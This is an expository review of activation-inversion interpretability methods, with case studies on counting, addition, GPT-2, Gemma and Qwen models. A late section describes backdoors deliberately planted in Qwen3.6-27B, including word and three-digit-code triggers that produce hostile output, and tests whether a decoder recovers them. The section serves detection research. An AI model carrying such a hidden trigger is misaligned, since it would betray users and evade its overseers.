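We can list an ε-preimage in full only if 𝒳 is small. For example, we can easily run a small addition model on all 810,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 100 to 999. But the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, and a randomly chosen text would almost never produce an activation near the given one. Both methods therefore train an inversion decoder to propose likely members.

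Huang and colleagues run the studied model on many inputs to collect training examples for the decoder. Each example consists of an activation, a label for the site it came from, and the input that produced it. The decoder receives the activation and the label, and learns to predict the input token by token. They used 100 million examples for the model that counts letters.

The decoder for the smaller tasks has six MLP layers that process the activation and a two-layer transformer that generates the text. The transformer's attention heads can attend to the processed activation as if it were one more token. The same design was sufficient for GPT-2 Small, but for the much larger GPT-2 XL, Huang and colleagues generated the text with a pretrained GPT-2 Medium. They first trained a separate decoder for each site, which became impractical with many sites, so they added the site label.

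A decoder that perfectly recovered inputs from activations would be useless for finding neighbours, because an activation almost always identifies its input and the decoder would return the same text every time. Even a token with an attention weight of 0.0001 could change the activation enough for such a decoder to identify it. Real decoders can't detect differences that small, but they still tend to concentrate probability on too few inputs.

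Huang and colleagues spread the samples out in two ways. First, they raise the temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely. If the decoder assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two possible next tokens, a temperature of 2 takes the square root of each and rescales them to sum to 1, which gives 0.75 and 0.25.

The second is to add random noise to ẑ before the decoder reads it. Typically, each coordinate gets an independent error with a standard deviation one tenth that of the coordinates of ẑ. If those coordinates average roughly zero, the whole error is about a tenth as long as ẑ. This matches the tolerance that Huang and colleagues use for counting and addition, which is 0.1 times the length of ẑ.

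They draw samples at several temperatures, with and without noise, and run the studied model on each sample to measure the sample's real distance from ẑ. They then select about 100 samples for inspection, aiming for 60 to 80 percent from inside the set. The samples outside the set show which changes to the input move the activation.

To see which words in a sample depend on the activation, they compare the decoder's probabilities with those of a decoder that doesn't receive it. If a word is much more likely with the activation than without it, the activation is probably why it appears.

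### Correct samples and missing samples

Sampling can fail by including inputs outside the ε-preimage or by missing some kinds of input within it. Huang and colleagues call the corresponding requirements correctness and completeness.

An input belongs to the ε-preimage because of the activation it produces in the studied model, regardless of who or what wrote it. Researchers can therefore check each sample's membership by recomputing its distance in that model, without trusting the decoder. In the letter-counting task, 67.7 percent of the samples at temperature 1 lay inside the ε-preimage, on average over the sites. The other third take some computing time but do no harm, because the recomputed distances show which ones they are.

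There is no equally simple check for completeness. Suppose a decoder writes only sentences about leave. At site A it might propose "John is on leave today." and "John is on leave this week." Both are members, so we might conclude that the activation encodes being on leave. Missing members tend to make us credit the activation with more than it encodes.

Huang and colleagues argue that training discourages such gaps, because a decoder that never generated some kind of input would have a high loss on it. This is only partly convincing, because if a kind of input makes up 0.1 percent of the training data, the decoder can handle it badly without raising the average loss much.

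The decoder is also trained to reproduce the sentence that produced an activation, such as "John has a cute dog.", not to propose that sentence's neighbours. It will propose the same sentence for a query about John's leave only to the extent that it can't tell the two activations apart. A better decoder can tell more activations apart, which weakens the argument and makes the added temperature and noise more important.

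The addition task, where Huang and colleagues could list every input, provides more direct evidence. For each of eight randomly chosen activations, they computed the distance to all 810,000 inputs and the probability that the decoder would write each one. No input close to the query activation had a disproportionately low probability. At temperature 1 without noise, inputs near the edge of the set sometimes had low probabilities, but raising the temperature to 2 or adding noise made the probabilities more even. This is good evidence for short sums, but English sentences vary in many more ways, and nobody can list them all.

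For language, researchers can construct counterexamples instead. If all the samples are about John, they can write sentences about other people, run the studied model on them, and check whether any fall inside the set. None did in Huang and colleagues' experiments. The strictest test uses sentences that differ from the query only in the feature being tested, such as "Joan is on leave today.", because these are the most likely to fall inside.

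The number of samples matters too. If one in 30 of the decoder's samples lacks the feature, 100 independent samples will all have it about 3 percent of the time. If one in 1,000 lacks it, all 100 will have it about 90 percent of the time.

### Control layers and training noise

Luo and colleagues redesigned the decoder to produce members more efficiently. They build it on GPT-2 Small, whichever model they are studying. They first fine-tune GPT-2 Small on inputs for the task, so that it learns what a typical input looks like, then freeze it and add control layers that feed in the activation.

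Let h be the decoder's internal vector at the position where it is writing. A control layer computes three vectors,

q = Qh + b₁, c = Kẑ + b₂, v = Vẑ + b₃,

and adds tanh(q · c) v to h. The layer learns the matrices Q, K and V and the vectors b₁, b₂ and b₃. The vector v contains material from the activation, and the factor tanh(q · c), which lies between −1 and 1, determines how much of it enters at this point in the text. The factor can be large where the decoder is about to write the subject's name, for example, and close to zero elsewhere.

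Ordinary attention weights add up to 1, so if the decoder attended only to a single activation, that activation would always get a weight of 1, whatever the decoder had written so far. Huang and colleagues' design instead divides the weights between the activation and the tokens of the text.

The matrix V starts at zero, so at first the activation has no influence and the decoder generates typical inputs. The control layers then learn how the activation should affect what the decoder generates. Each site has its own linear transformation, which puts its activations into a common format, so one decoder can handle many sites.

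The other change is to add noise during training. Without it, Luo and colleagues found that the decoder tended to memorise which input belonged to which activation. Bayes' rule shows why noise helps. Suppose input x occurs with probability p(x), and noise turns f(x) into a vector y with density proportional to k(D(y, f(x))/ε). If all we know is that y = ẑ, the probability that the input was x is

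p(x | ẑ) = p(x) k(D(f(x), ẑ)/ε) / Σ p(x′) k(D(f(x′), ẑ)/ε),

where the sum runs over all inputs x′ in 𝒳. Apart from the factor p(x), this is P(x; ẑ). The best possible decoder for the noisy training data therefore spreads its samples over the whole neighbourhood in the right proportions. It no longer gains anything by returning the query every time.

The factor p(x) makes common inputs appear more often. If sentences about leave are ten times as common as sentences about dogs, the decoder should generate them ten times as often when both are the same distance from ẑ.

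The derivation needs some care with cosine distance, which Luo and colleagues use in most of their experiments. Cosine distance compares only the directions of two vectors, so it doesn't limit the noisy vector's length. Luo and colleagues therefore keep that length within 10 percent of the original.

InverseScope compares its decoder with InversionView by refusal rate, the share of samples that fall outside the ε-preimage. The comparison covers all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small on the template sentences about Mary and John. In the 2025 version of the paper, the average refusal rate falls from 10.2 percent with InversionView to 3.5 percent with InverseScope, and the rate for the worst head falls from 60.5 to 31.7 percent.

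We would need about 104 samples instead of 111 to collect 100 members at the average rate, and about 146 instead of 253 at the worst head's rate, so the saving is considerable only where sampling was hard. But the refusal rate doesn't measure completeness, because a decoder that always returned the query input would have a refusal rate of zero.

### The feature consistency rate

It is laborious to read samples for hundreds of attention heads, and a few exceptions among the samples make a verdict of "encoded" or "not encoded" too crude. Luo and colleagues therefore turn the inference into a score. A person or a language model first reads some samples and suggests a feature. The researcher then writes it as a function F, which may be a fixed rule or a question put to a language model. The feature consistency rate is the probability that a sample has the same label as the query, averaged over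 many queries:

FCR(F) = E₍x̂, ẑ₎ [ Pr( F(x) = F(x̂) ) ], with x drawn from P(x; ẑ).

For example, suppose we draw ten samples for each of three queries. If 10, 9 and 8 of the samples share their query's label, the rate is 27/30 = 0.9.

Whether 0.9 is high depends on the base rate, the probability that two inputs drawn at random share a label. If label i occurs with probability pᵢ, the base rate is Σ pᵢ². We can correct for it with (FCR − base rate) / (1 − base rate), which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect consistency:

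| Feature | Base rate | FCR | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 100 equally common names | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| One of two equally common labels | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| One of two labels, split 95 to 5 | 0.905 | 0.90 | −0.05 |

In the last row, the neighbours of an activation agree with it slightly less often than random inputs would.

Luo and colleagues often compare the same feature across heads or layers. The base rate is the same at every site, so it doesn't affect the ranking. It matters when we compare different features or want to know whether a single rate is high. InverseScope makes the base rate easy to estimate, because the fine-tuned GPT-2 without its control layers generates typical inputs for the task.

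Correlated features can make even a corrected score misleading. Suppose half of all sentences are about John and half are about Mary. John is on leave in 95 percent of his sentences, and Mary in 5 percent of hers. If an activation encodes only the name, its neighbours are random sentences about the same person, so they share the query's label for "on leave" with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. The person is on leave in half of all sentences, so the base rate is 0.5. The corrected score is 0.81, which wrongly suggests that the activation encodes being on leave.

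To avoid this, we can compute the base rate among sentences about the same person. The base rate is then also 0.905, so the corrected score is 0. But we can only choose this comparison if we already suspect that the name matters.

The rate also depends on the tolerance ε. It approaches 1 for every feature as ε approaches 0, because only the query remains in the set, and it falls to the base rate as ε becomes very large. Because the rate is an average, a value of 0.9 may mean that nearly all activations encode the feature fairly well, or that most encode it perfectly and a few hardly at all. The rates for individual queries distinguish these two cases.

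### Larger models and longer texts

Huang and colleagues applied InversionView to models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The first version of Luo and colleagues' *InverseScope*, from 2025, reports results for models with up to 8 billion parameters, and the July 2026 version reports results for models with up to 14 billion.

The limit on input length has been harder to overcome. In September 2025, Luo and colleagues wrote that their method was reliable only for inputs of tens of tokens, because the distribution of inputs becomes much more complex as texts get longer. In the abstract of the 2026 version, they say that the method generalises to inputs outside its training distribution, but they make no claim about longer ones.

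De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, worked with a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, and with activations from much longer texts. Their decoder is a copy of the studied model. It first learns to reproduce short texts from their activations, much like the earlier decoders, with 8 to 64 tokens leading up to each activation. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes a text x for a given direction v and receives a reward based on

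s(v, x) = maxₜ cos(v, hₜ(x)).

Here hₜ(x) is the studied model's activation at position t of the new text, and cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction. In training, only the last 16 tokens count, and there is a small penalty for length. The reward depends on how close the new text's activation comes to the target activation, not on whether the decoder reproduces the original text.

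During this stage, the activations come from positions up to 2,048 tokens into a document, but the decoder writes at most 192 tokens. In the tests on held-out web documents, it wrote at most 64. A single text reached an average cosine similarity of 0.76 with the target, and the best of 64 texts reached 0.85. (Both figures are for vectors from which the researchers subtracted the average activation, since activations otherwise look similar simply because they share a large common part.)

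The best match in a corpus of 10 million tokens reached only 0.57. This figure rose by about 0.025 with each doubling of the corpus, so if the trend continued, a search would need well over a billion tokens to equal a single generated text. The generated texts also read fairly naturally. Another language model, Gemma-4-31B, gave them slightly higher probabilities than it gave the original passages.

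These matches are looser than those in the earlier work. A similarity of 0.85 is a cosine distance of 0.15, while Huang and colleagues used a tolerance of 0.1 for GPT-2, although they didn't subtract the average. Because the decoder writes only short texts, its samples never include the long members of the set, so a feature that takes a thousand tokens to express can't appear in them.

Completeness is also a problem for the short texts. The reward encourages the decoder to find one text that matches well, and doesn't penalise it for writing similar texts repeatedly. De Schamphelaere and colleagues measured the effect on directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many directions, each ideally responding to one kind of text. By a standard measure of diversity, eight generated texts were equivalent to about 2.2 distinct ones, compared with 2.9 for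 eight passages from a corpus.

They then asked a language model to describe each direction from the texts. Descriptions based on generated texts matched 38 percent of the new passages that activated the direction, compared with 71 percent for descriptions based on corpus passages. The descriptions based on generated texts also matched fewer of the passages that didn't activate it, so they were too narrow, as they should be if the generated texts leave out part of the set. De Schamphelaere and colleagues blame the low diversity of the generated texts. But selecting more varied ones didn't close the gap, which suggests that the decoder didn't produce some kinds of text at all.

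For 6.5 percent of the directions, none of 64 generated texts produced a strong enough response. Directions related to lists and tables were especially difficult, with a failure rate of 29 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for directions related to topics. Another language model could write texts that activated the difficult directions after seeing examples from the corpus, so suitable texts existed and the decoder had failed to find them.

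## What the method found in models whose workings could be checked

We can check readings of ε-preimages only on activations whose content we can also find out in another way. Huang and colleagues therefore started with two small transformers they had trained themselves and a task in GPT-2 Small that other researchers had already explained. Luo and colleagues also chose mostly tasks with published results. This is a sensible way to test a method, but it probably makes the method look a little better than it is. The researchers knew which inputs to include and roughly which features to look for, and nobody would know that for an unexplained behaviour of a large model.

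### Counting letters

The first model reads a string such as "vzvcv|v:" and predicts how many times the letter after the bar appears before the bar, here 3. Every string contains three different letters, each appearing one to nine times. The model has two layers with one attention head each. Huang and colleagues trained it on three quarters of 1.56 million strings, and it was right on 99.53 percent of the rest.

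In the first layer, the letter after the bar attends to its earlier occurrences, so the counting presumably happens there. The ε-preimages at that letter's position show that the MLP then makes the count clear. For one string, the letter is "a" and the count is 7. Before the MLP, the letter is already clear, since all the samples have "a" after the bar, but strings with eight a's are only about 0.065 away, within the tolerance of 0.1. After the MLP, the samples inside the set all have seven a's and lie within 0.016, while the closest sample with a different count is 0.158 away.

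In the second layer, the colon attends almost entirely to the letter after the bar and copies information from it. The inputs in the colon's ε-preimage still share the same count, but the letter being counted now varies widely. This means the model has mostly dropped the letter's identity, which is no longer needed, and the attention weights alone couldn't have shown that.

Huang and colleagues checked the reading by patching. In each test string, they changed one character before the bar, which changed the count. They recorded the head outputs on the changed string, then ran the model on the original string and replaced its head outputs with the recorded ones, one after another. After each replacement, they measured how far the model's preference had moved from the old count to the new one.

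If the interpretation is right, the count passes along a single path, from the first layer's head output at the letter to the second layer's head output at the colon. Replacing either output should then have the full effect, and replacing both should add nothing further. Both predictions held on average over the test set.

The experiment confirms the route the count takes. It doesn't test whether the letter is missing from the colon's activation, because the queried letter is the same in the original and changed strings. The distances are the only evidence on that question.

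A second round of patching showed that the first reading was incomplete. This time the replacement activations came from random strings with a different count, which could also differ in length and in the letter they asked about. Other activations now mattered as well, notably the position vectors. Longer strings tend to contain more of every letter, so the position of the colon gives a rough estimate of the count. Huang and colleagues went back to the ε-preimages, which helped them identify what the first reading had missed. The members at the colon were roughly as long as the query, whatever the count was. They also found approximate counts at the bar and in the colon's first-layer head output.

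### Adding three-digit numbers

The addition model, which continues strings such as "B362+405=", got 98.01 percent of held-out sums right. It writes the answer from left to right, so at the equals sign it already has to compute whether the lower digits produce a carry.

At the equals sign, three of the four heads in the first layer encode the hundreds digits. Their outputs hardly change when the other digits change or when the two numbers swap hundreds digits. A single head may encode only one of the two hundreds digits, but together the three always encode both. The fourth head encodes the tens digits approximately. After the attention heads, the residual stream encodes the hundreds digits exactly, but for the tens digits it mainly encodes whether they add up to 10 or more. The second layer mostly passes this information on.

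A head's output can encode information about tokens that the head hardly attends to. For one sum, the fourth head attended almost solely to an 8 in the tens place of the second number, yet the first number's tens digit was at least 4 in every member of the output's ε-preimage. The output reflected that digit because the head would have distributed its attention differently if the digit had been smaller. Huang and colleagues confirmed this by writing sums with smaller digits, which had very different attention weights and activations far from the original.

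The patching experiments for this model are the most thorough in either study. Huang and colleagues replaced head outputs at the equals sign with outputs from a sum with different hundreds digits and, in a separate experiment, from a sum with different tens digits. For the hundreds digits, the first three heads mattered and the fourth did not. For the tens digits, the fourth head was important, and the heads in the second layer depended on it. They repeated these experiments for the later digits of the answer, where the model uses partly different routes for three-digit and four-digit answers. The most influential activation missing from their diagrams of these routes accounted for only 5.92 percent of the total effect in its experiment.

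They also tested an activation that seemed to encode nothing. After the first layer, the activations at the plus sign for any two inputs are at most 0.0184 apart, so with a tolerance of 0.1, the ε-preimage contains every input. Replacing this activation with its average over the test set made practically no difference to any digit of the answer. This supports the assumption that later layers respond in much the same way to activations within ε of each other, though only for one site in one small model.

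#### Digits or their sum

The model usually stores 2 and 5 differently from 3 and 4, even though only the sum of the two digits matters for addition. The ε-preimage of an activation that encodes 2 and 5 contains other addition problems with the digits 2 and 5, in either order, but not problems with 3 and 4.

Pairs of digits that add up to 9 can be an exception. One head in the second layer gives nearly the same output for 920 + 878 as for 966 + 831 (distance 0.030) and 935 + 864 (distance 0.051). The tens digits in these three sums are 2 and 7, 6 and 3, and 3 and 6.

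A sum of 9 in the tens place is special because a carry from the ones place then changes the hundreds digit. In 352 + 441 = 793, the ones digits produce no carry, so the hundreds digit stays 7. In 352 + 449 = 801, they do produce one, which turns the 9 into a 10 and the 7 into an 8. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model groups pairs of tens digits that add up to 9 because they all need the same special treatment. This is plausible, but the patching experiments test where information about the digits moves in the model, not how the model groups the pairs.

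Researchers could discover this by noticing that the tens digits in the samples kept adding up to 9. To train a probe for it, they would have had to suspect it beforehand.

#### The missing carry

The reading also predicts which sums the model gets wrong. Huang and colleagues found no reliable path that brings information about the ones digits to the equals sign. The model should therefore have trouble only with sums whose tens digits add up to 9. When they checked the errors, all of them were on sums of this kind.

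On these sums the model is right 80.06 percent of the time in the test set and 80.45 percent in the training set. Guessing whether there is a carry would be right 50 percent of the time, so the model must get some information about the ones digits. It can't simply have memorised the answers, since it does almost as well on sums it hasn't seen. Two heads in the second layer occasionally contain a faint trace of the ones digits.

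The tens digits add up to 9 in a tenth of all sums. An error rate of about 20 percent on those sums gives 2 percent overall, which is the model's entire error rate. I find this agreement more convincing than a patching result would be, because the prediction concerns the model's ordinary behaviour and could easily have been wrong.

Huang and colleagues also asked the language model Claude 3 to interpret samples from the addition model. Its descriptions captured the main information in almost all cases, though with some flaws.

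### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small

A model trained on ordinary text is a harder test. When GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", it has to identify the indirect object, the person who receives the drink. Wang and colleagues had explained how the model does this task, called indirect object identification, in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They used patching and several other methods designed for the purpose, and found a circuit (a set of components that together produce a behaviour) of 26 attention heads.

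Roughly, the circuit works in three steps:

1. At the second "John", some heads detect that this name has occurred before.
2. Other heads bring this information to the final "to". It makes the heads that act there attend less to John.
3. Those heads, the name movers, attend to Mary instead and copy her name, which the model then predicts.

Huang and colleagues trained a decoder on sentences of this type, sampled from the ε-preimage of each head's output, and compared what the samples had in common with Wang and colleagues' account:

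| Heads | What they pass on, according to Wang and colleagues | What the ε-preimages have in common |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | Mary's name | Mary's name |
| 2 negative name movers | Mary's name, but making it less likely | Mary's name |
| 4 S-inhibition heads (step 2) | John's name and position | John's position; in two heads also his name |
| 3 duplicate-token heads (step 1) | Position of the first "John" | Position in one head, John's name in two |
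| 2 previous-token heads | John's name, to the word after it | John's name, at least usually |
| 4 induction heads (step 1) | Position of the first "John" | Position in three heads, almost nothing in one |
| 8 backup name movers | One or both names | One or both names |

("Position" here means whether John comes before or after Mary. The backup name movers take over if an experimenter disables the normal ones.)

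The two accounts differ on only three heads. Two are the duplicate-token heads, which seem to encode the name "John" rather than its position. Wang and colleagues observed that these heads attend to the first "John" but only assumed that they copy its position, so InversionView's account may well be correct.

The third is an induction head, labelled 5.9 (layer 5, head 9, both counted from zero). Wang and colleagues had found by patching that it influences the prediction, but its ε-preimage contains almost every kind of sentence in the data. Huang and colleagues suggest that the head may detect that the text contains two names, one of them repeated. Every sentence in the decoder's training data has this property, so the samples can't reveal it. Testing this would require adding ordinary text to the inputs, which they leave to future work.

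Huang and colleagues checked their findings for this task against experiments that Wang and colleagues had already published, and did no new patching. This is a fairly good check because the two groups used such different methods. For example, Wang and colleagues had to construct several sets of sentences to separate John's name from his position in the S-inhibition heads, whereas the samples showed both directly. But Huang and colleagues read the samples by eye and already knew the published answer.

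The logit lens does much worse on most of these heads. When Huang and colleagues applied the model's final step to the output of name mover 9.9, the right name was among the 30 most favoured tokens for 99.5 percent of sentences. They did the same for six heads that affect the prediction only through later heads. The best result came from an S-inhibition head that should make John's name less likely. For 7.5 percent of sentences, his name was among the 30 most suppressed tokens and was suppressed more than any other name. These heads write information for other heads to use, and that information need not look like a prediction.

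#### All 144 heads

In the September 2025 version of *InverseScope*, Luo and colleagues applied their method to all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small. They computed each head's feature consistency rate for two features, the name that occurs twice (the subject) and the name that occurs once (the object). Ranking the heads by these rates requires no knowledge of the circuit, although the researchers do have to know that the two names matter.

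The results agree with the earlier ones. Head 9.6, a name mover, has a high rate for the object. In an example where Mary gives John a drink, all ten samples for name mover 9.9 keep John as the recipient, and all ten for S-inhibition head 7.9 keep Mary as the giver.

Head 9.3, which isn't part of the published circuit, doesn't clearly encode either name. But in ten of the eleven samples that Luo and colleagues show for it, the object being given is still a drink. They noticed this only by reading the samples. The ranking would not have shown it, because nobody had defined a feature for the object. They take it as a sign of how complex the circuit is, but it might equally mean that heads encode things unrelated to the task, and they didn't patch the head to test this.

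### Recalling facts in GPT-2 XL

Huang and colleagues also tried GPT-2 XL, a much larger model with 1.5 billion parameters. Given "LGA 775 is created by", it should continue with "Intel". The prompt has a subject (LGA 775, a processor socket) and a relation (created by), and the model has to supply the attribute that fits both.

They picked the 25 heads from the upper half of the model that contribute most often to the vector at the last position. The decoder produced too few varied samples within a cosine distance of 0.1, so they raised the tolerance to 0.25, which made the readings coarser than for the other tasks.

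Six of the heads almost always encode only the relation, if they encode anything. For example, the ε-preimage contains statements about many subjects that all end in "developed by". Five heads almost always encode something about the subject. For a Czech subject, the members of one head's ε-preimage mention Prague, Bohemia or the word "Czech". The other 14 heads encode the subject for some prompts and the relation for others, and sometimes both.

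More surprisingly, what the subject-encoding heads encode doesn't seem to depend much on the question. One activation encodes that the subject is related to soccer. Its prompt asks about the sport, but its closest neighbour is a statement about which language someone speaks. Another activation encodes "related to audio", although the prompt asks who owns the product. In most cases, the heads seem to pass on whatever is most characteristic of the subject. Different heads can pass on different things. For Joseph Schumpeter, the Austrian economist, one head encodes his profession and another encodes the part of Europe he came from.

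Geva and colleagues earlier found evidence that the model uses the relation to look up the requested attribute. Huang and colleagues think that adding together the contributions of separate attention heads could explain much of the same evidence. Some heads make everything associated with LGA 775 more likely, such as chips, hardware and Intel, while others make typical creators more likely, such as Apple, Nintendo and Intel. Intel is in both groups, so it becomes the most likely answer when the model adds these contributions. Huang and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, since they studied only 25 heads and the model may look up attributes elsewhere.

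They did no patching here either. They found that the logit lens often shows the same information in these heads, which is some confirmation, but the logit lens is also an observational method.

In one case, the ε-preimage also predicts a mistake. York University is in Canada and the University of York is in England. For one activation that encodes "related to Canada", the ε-preimage correctly includes York University and excludes the University of York, but it also includes "U of York". When Huang and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL the prompt "U of York is located in", its most likely continuations included "Toronto" and "Canada". With "University of York", they included "Yorkshire" and "England". As with the addition errors, the prediction concerned the model's normal output. Huang and colleagues found this single example while looking through the samples, so we don't know how often such predictions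 would be right.

### Attributes of entities in Gemma-2-2B

In the 2025 version of *InverseScope*, Luo and colleagues compare their method with sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many directions. They use RAVEL, a dataset of prompts that are each completed with one attribute of an entity. For example, "People in [City] usually speak" is completed with the city's language.

For each layer of Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, they tried to tell from the residual stream at the last token which attribute the prompt asked for. With InverseScope, they generated a text from the activation and checked which of the dataset's templates it matched, counting a text that matched none as a failure. This accuracy equals the feature consistency rate. With the sparse autoencoders, they chose the one direction that best indicated each attribute and checked whether it was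 active.

InverseScope was more accurate in every layer than both a large general-purpose set of autoencoders and a smaller set that Luo and colleagues had trained on RAVEL. In the results from InverseScope and the RAVEL-trained autoencoders, information about the attribute builds up gradually over the layers, whereas the results from the general-purpose autoencoders show sudden jumps. Luo and colleagues find the gradual increase more believable because each layer only adds to the residual stream.

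I would interpret this comparison cautiously. If the prompt is "People in Paris usually speak", the generated text "People in Osaka usually speak" counts as correct. This shows that the activation encodes a question about language, which one could also tell from the word "speak", but not that it encodes French. The test is also somewhat uneven because it compares a whole trained decoder with a single direction per attribute. Several directions together might do better.

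RAVEL was designed for interventions, in which an experimenter changes one attribute inside the model and checks that the others stay the same. Luo and colleagues left these out because they wanted to measure what an activation encodes, not how it affects behaviour. Patching has therefore neither confirmed nor contradicted this result.

### Task first, then query

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Given

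mile → mile, cup → coupe, fact → fait, lead →

a model should continue with "plomb", the French word for the metal. Hendel and colleagues showed in 2023 that certain activations contain the task in a form that works for other words too. They recorded the activation at the last position of a prompt like this one, and patched it into the same place in a prompt without examples, such as "black →". If the model then answers "noir", the activation has told it to translate into French. If it answers "plomb", the activation contained the answer to the first prompt.

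This transfer works only in a few middle layers. In earlier layers the patched model doesn't translate, and in later ones it tends to give the answer to the first prompt. To explain why, Luo and colleagues, again in the 2025 version, studied translation between English and French, Italian or Spanish, with three examples per prompt. For each layer they computed the feature consistency rate of the attention output at two features, the task (such as English to French) and the query (the word to translate).

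In Gemma-2-2B, the attention outputs of roughly the first 13 layers consistently encode neither the task nor the query. The task appears around layer 13 and the query at about layer 16. Between those layers, the residual stream at the last position contains the task but not yet the query word. An activation taken from there can therefore make the model translate "black" without also carrying over the word "lead". After the query appears, the activation represents a particular answer.

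The patching results fit this account well. The layers where the attention outputs encode only the task are the same layers where the patched model translates the new word correctly. Luo and colleagues found the same order in LLaMA-2-7B, where the task is present without the query in layers 12 to 14 and the query appears after layer 15. This is the only InverseScope result that they compared with their own patching experiment.

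Although the two sets of curves agree, nobody intervened on the supposed cause. According to Luo and colleagues, the task is still present after layer 16, but the query masks it. We could test this by removing the attention outputs that bring in the query. If Luo and colleagues are right, activations from later layers should then also make the model translate "black" correctly.

### Analogies between sentences

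The 2026 version of *InverseScope*, which Luo and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, adds a report of linear analogies between the activations of whole sentences. In the classic example with single words, the vector for "king", minus the vector for "man", plus the vector for "woman", lies close to the vector for "queen". With sentences, one might take the activation of "Mary is a doctor.", subtract that of "John is a doctor.", add that of "John is a teacher.", and hope that the decoder writes "Mary is a teacher."

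If this works, the activations encode the person and the job so that we can change one without changing the other, which no single ε-preimage could show. But the decoder might also succeed without such an encoding, because three sentences about two people and two jobs already contain every word of the answer.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes a control for a similar problem with single words. The second model in that study describes vectors in words, and the test is whether its description of a vector composed from three words of an analogy mentions the fourth. The description might mention the fourth word only because that word is associated with the third. The researchers therefore also had the model describe the third word's activation alone, and looked separately at the analogies where that description never mentioned the answer.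 This control, and another based on which input words the descriptions mention, indicate that the answer does come from the composed vector.

Analogies of either kind are evidence about geometry, but they don't show that the studied model itself performs such additions. Finding that out would require patching.

### Concepts and backdoors planted in advance

With larger models, planting an answer is often easier than finding a task that someone has already explained. De Schamphelaere and colleagues did this with Qwen3.6-27B, using the decoder they had trained to write texts matching a given direction.

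The first test used directions for 334 known concepts. Each direction was the average activation of 48 texts that express the concept minus the average of 48 texts that don't. The decoder wrote eight texts for each direction. Given these texts, another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, picked the right concept from ten candidates in 95.8 percent of cases, compared with 61.4 percent when given the best matches from a corpus of 10 million tokens. It reached 99.4 percent with held-out texts labelled as expressing the concept, so the decoder's score had little room for improvement.

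For comparison, De Schamphelaere and colleagues steered the model with each direction and showed the judge the resulting output. The judge identified 85.6 percent of the concepts this way. They also tested 119 directions for types of behaviour, which they had trained specifically to steer the model. For these, the judge identified 86.8 percent from the steered output and 83.7 percent from the decoder's texts. The decoder's texts are thus about as informative as the steered output, at least when the judge has only ten concepts to choose from.

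The second test used backdoors, which are hidden reactions to a trigger. For example, a backdoored model might write "rage, hate, destroy" whenever the text mentions Norway. De Schamphelaere and colleagues installed each backdoor as a very small change to the weights. The change responds to one direction in the residual stream (the read direction) and pushes the model along another (the write direction). If the decoder works, texts for the read direction should mention the trigger, and texts for the write direction should contain the planted words.

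For 32 backdoors triggered by an ordinary word, 69 percent of the texts for the read direction named the trigger. Corpus search, run on half of these backdoors, reached 49 percent. The 69 percent figure assumes the investigator knows whether to look at the direction or its opposite, which someone who doesn't know the trigger can't tell in advance. When the texts for both are counted, the figure falls to 35 percent. For the write directions, the decoder recovered the planted words more often than corpus search did.

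The other 16 backdoors had a three-digit code as the trigger, such as 864. None of the decoder's texts named the right code, and corpus search found it only 5 percent of the time. Yet these backdoors reacted to the right code in 95.3 percent of new prompts and to other codes in 0.1 percent, so the read direction must help to separate the right code from other numbers. However, the texts that match the direction most closely need not contain a number.

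## How the distance, the tolerance and the subspace decide the answer

An activation's ε-preimage depends on the choice of distance and tolerance, and can range from the query input alone to every possible input. The findings about counting, addition and GPT-2 come from settings between these extremes, so it matters how the researchers chose those settings and whether others would have given different answers.

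### Two distances

For counting and addition, Huang and colleagues used the Euclidean distance divided by the length of the query activation:

D(z, ẑ) = ‖z − ẑ‖ / ‖ẑ‖.

They divided by the length because activations are longer in some layers than in others. For GPT-2 they used cosine distance, 1 − cos(z, ẑ). Euclidean distance gave similar results on the sentences about Mary and John, but they considered cosine distance the better choice there.

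The tolerance was 0.1 for all three tasks, but 0.1 is looser under cosine distance than under relative Euclidean distance. For two vectors of equal length, the relative Euclidean distance r and the cosine distance c satisfy r = √(2c), so a cosine distance of 0.1 corresponds to a relative distance of about 0.45, and the 0.25 used for GPT-2 XL corresponds to about 0.71. The readings of GPT-2's heads are therefore much coarser than those of the counting model.

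Cosine distance also ignores length, so doubling a vector doesn't change its direction and gives a cosine distance of 0, but a relative distance of 1. *HOLE* (2025), which presents a tool for analysing the geometry of activations, recommends cosine distance as the default for transformers and Euclidean distance when differences in length are meaningful.

Cosine distance ignores length, and for residual stream vectors this has a good justification, since layer normalisation removes length before the next component receives the vector. The justification is weaker for the output of a single attention head. The model adds that output to the residual stream, so halving its length halves its contribution. With cosine distance, the ε-preimage of a head's output can therefore include inputs on which the head contributes almost nothing, as long as its output points in nearly the same direction.

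### Choosing the tolerance

Huang and colleagues write that they varied ε and "set it so we can read out coherent concepts". Choosing ε this way can let the researcher's expectations influence the result. Someone who expects an activation to encode the hundreds digits can adjust ε until the samples have the same hundreds digits.

Their main reply is that readings at different tolerances differ only in how much detail they include. They give the example of a first-layer head in the addition model, at the equals sign of 550 + 737. We can sort their samples by distance:

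| Tolerance | Hundreds digits in the sampled members |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 5 and 7, in that order |
| 0.05 | 5 and 7, in either order |
| 0.1 | 5 and either 6 or 7, in either order |
| 0.14 | 5 and any of 1, 6, 7, 8 or 9 |

These readings can't contradict one another, because the set at a smaller tolerance lies inside the set at a larger one. If every member of the larger set has a 5 in a hundreds place, so does every member of the smaller set.

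But this doesn't determine which row to report as the information the activation encodes. Huang and colleagues list three readings for this activation: 5 and 7 in order, 5 and 7 in either order, and a 5 somewhere in the hundreds places. Their usual tolerance of 0.1 instead gives "5 and either 6 or 7", which is less tidy. A preference for coherent concepts would tend to hide this kind of result.

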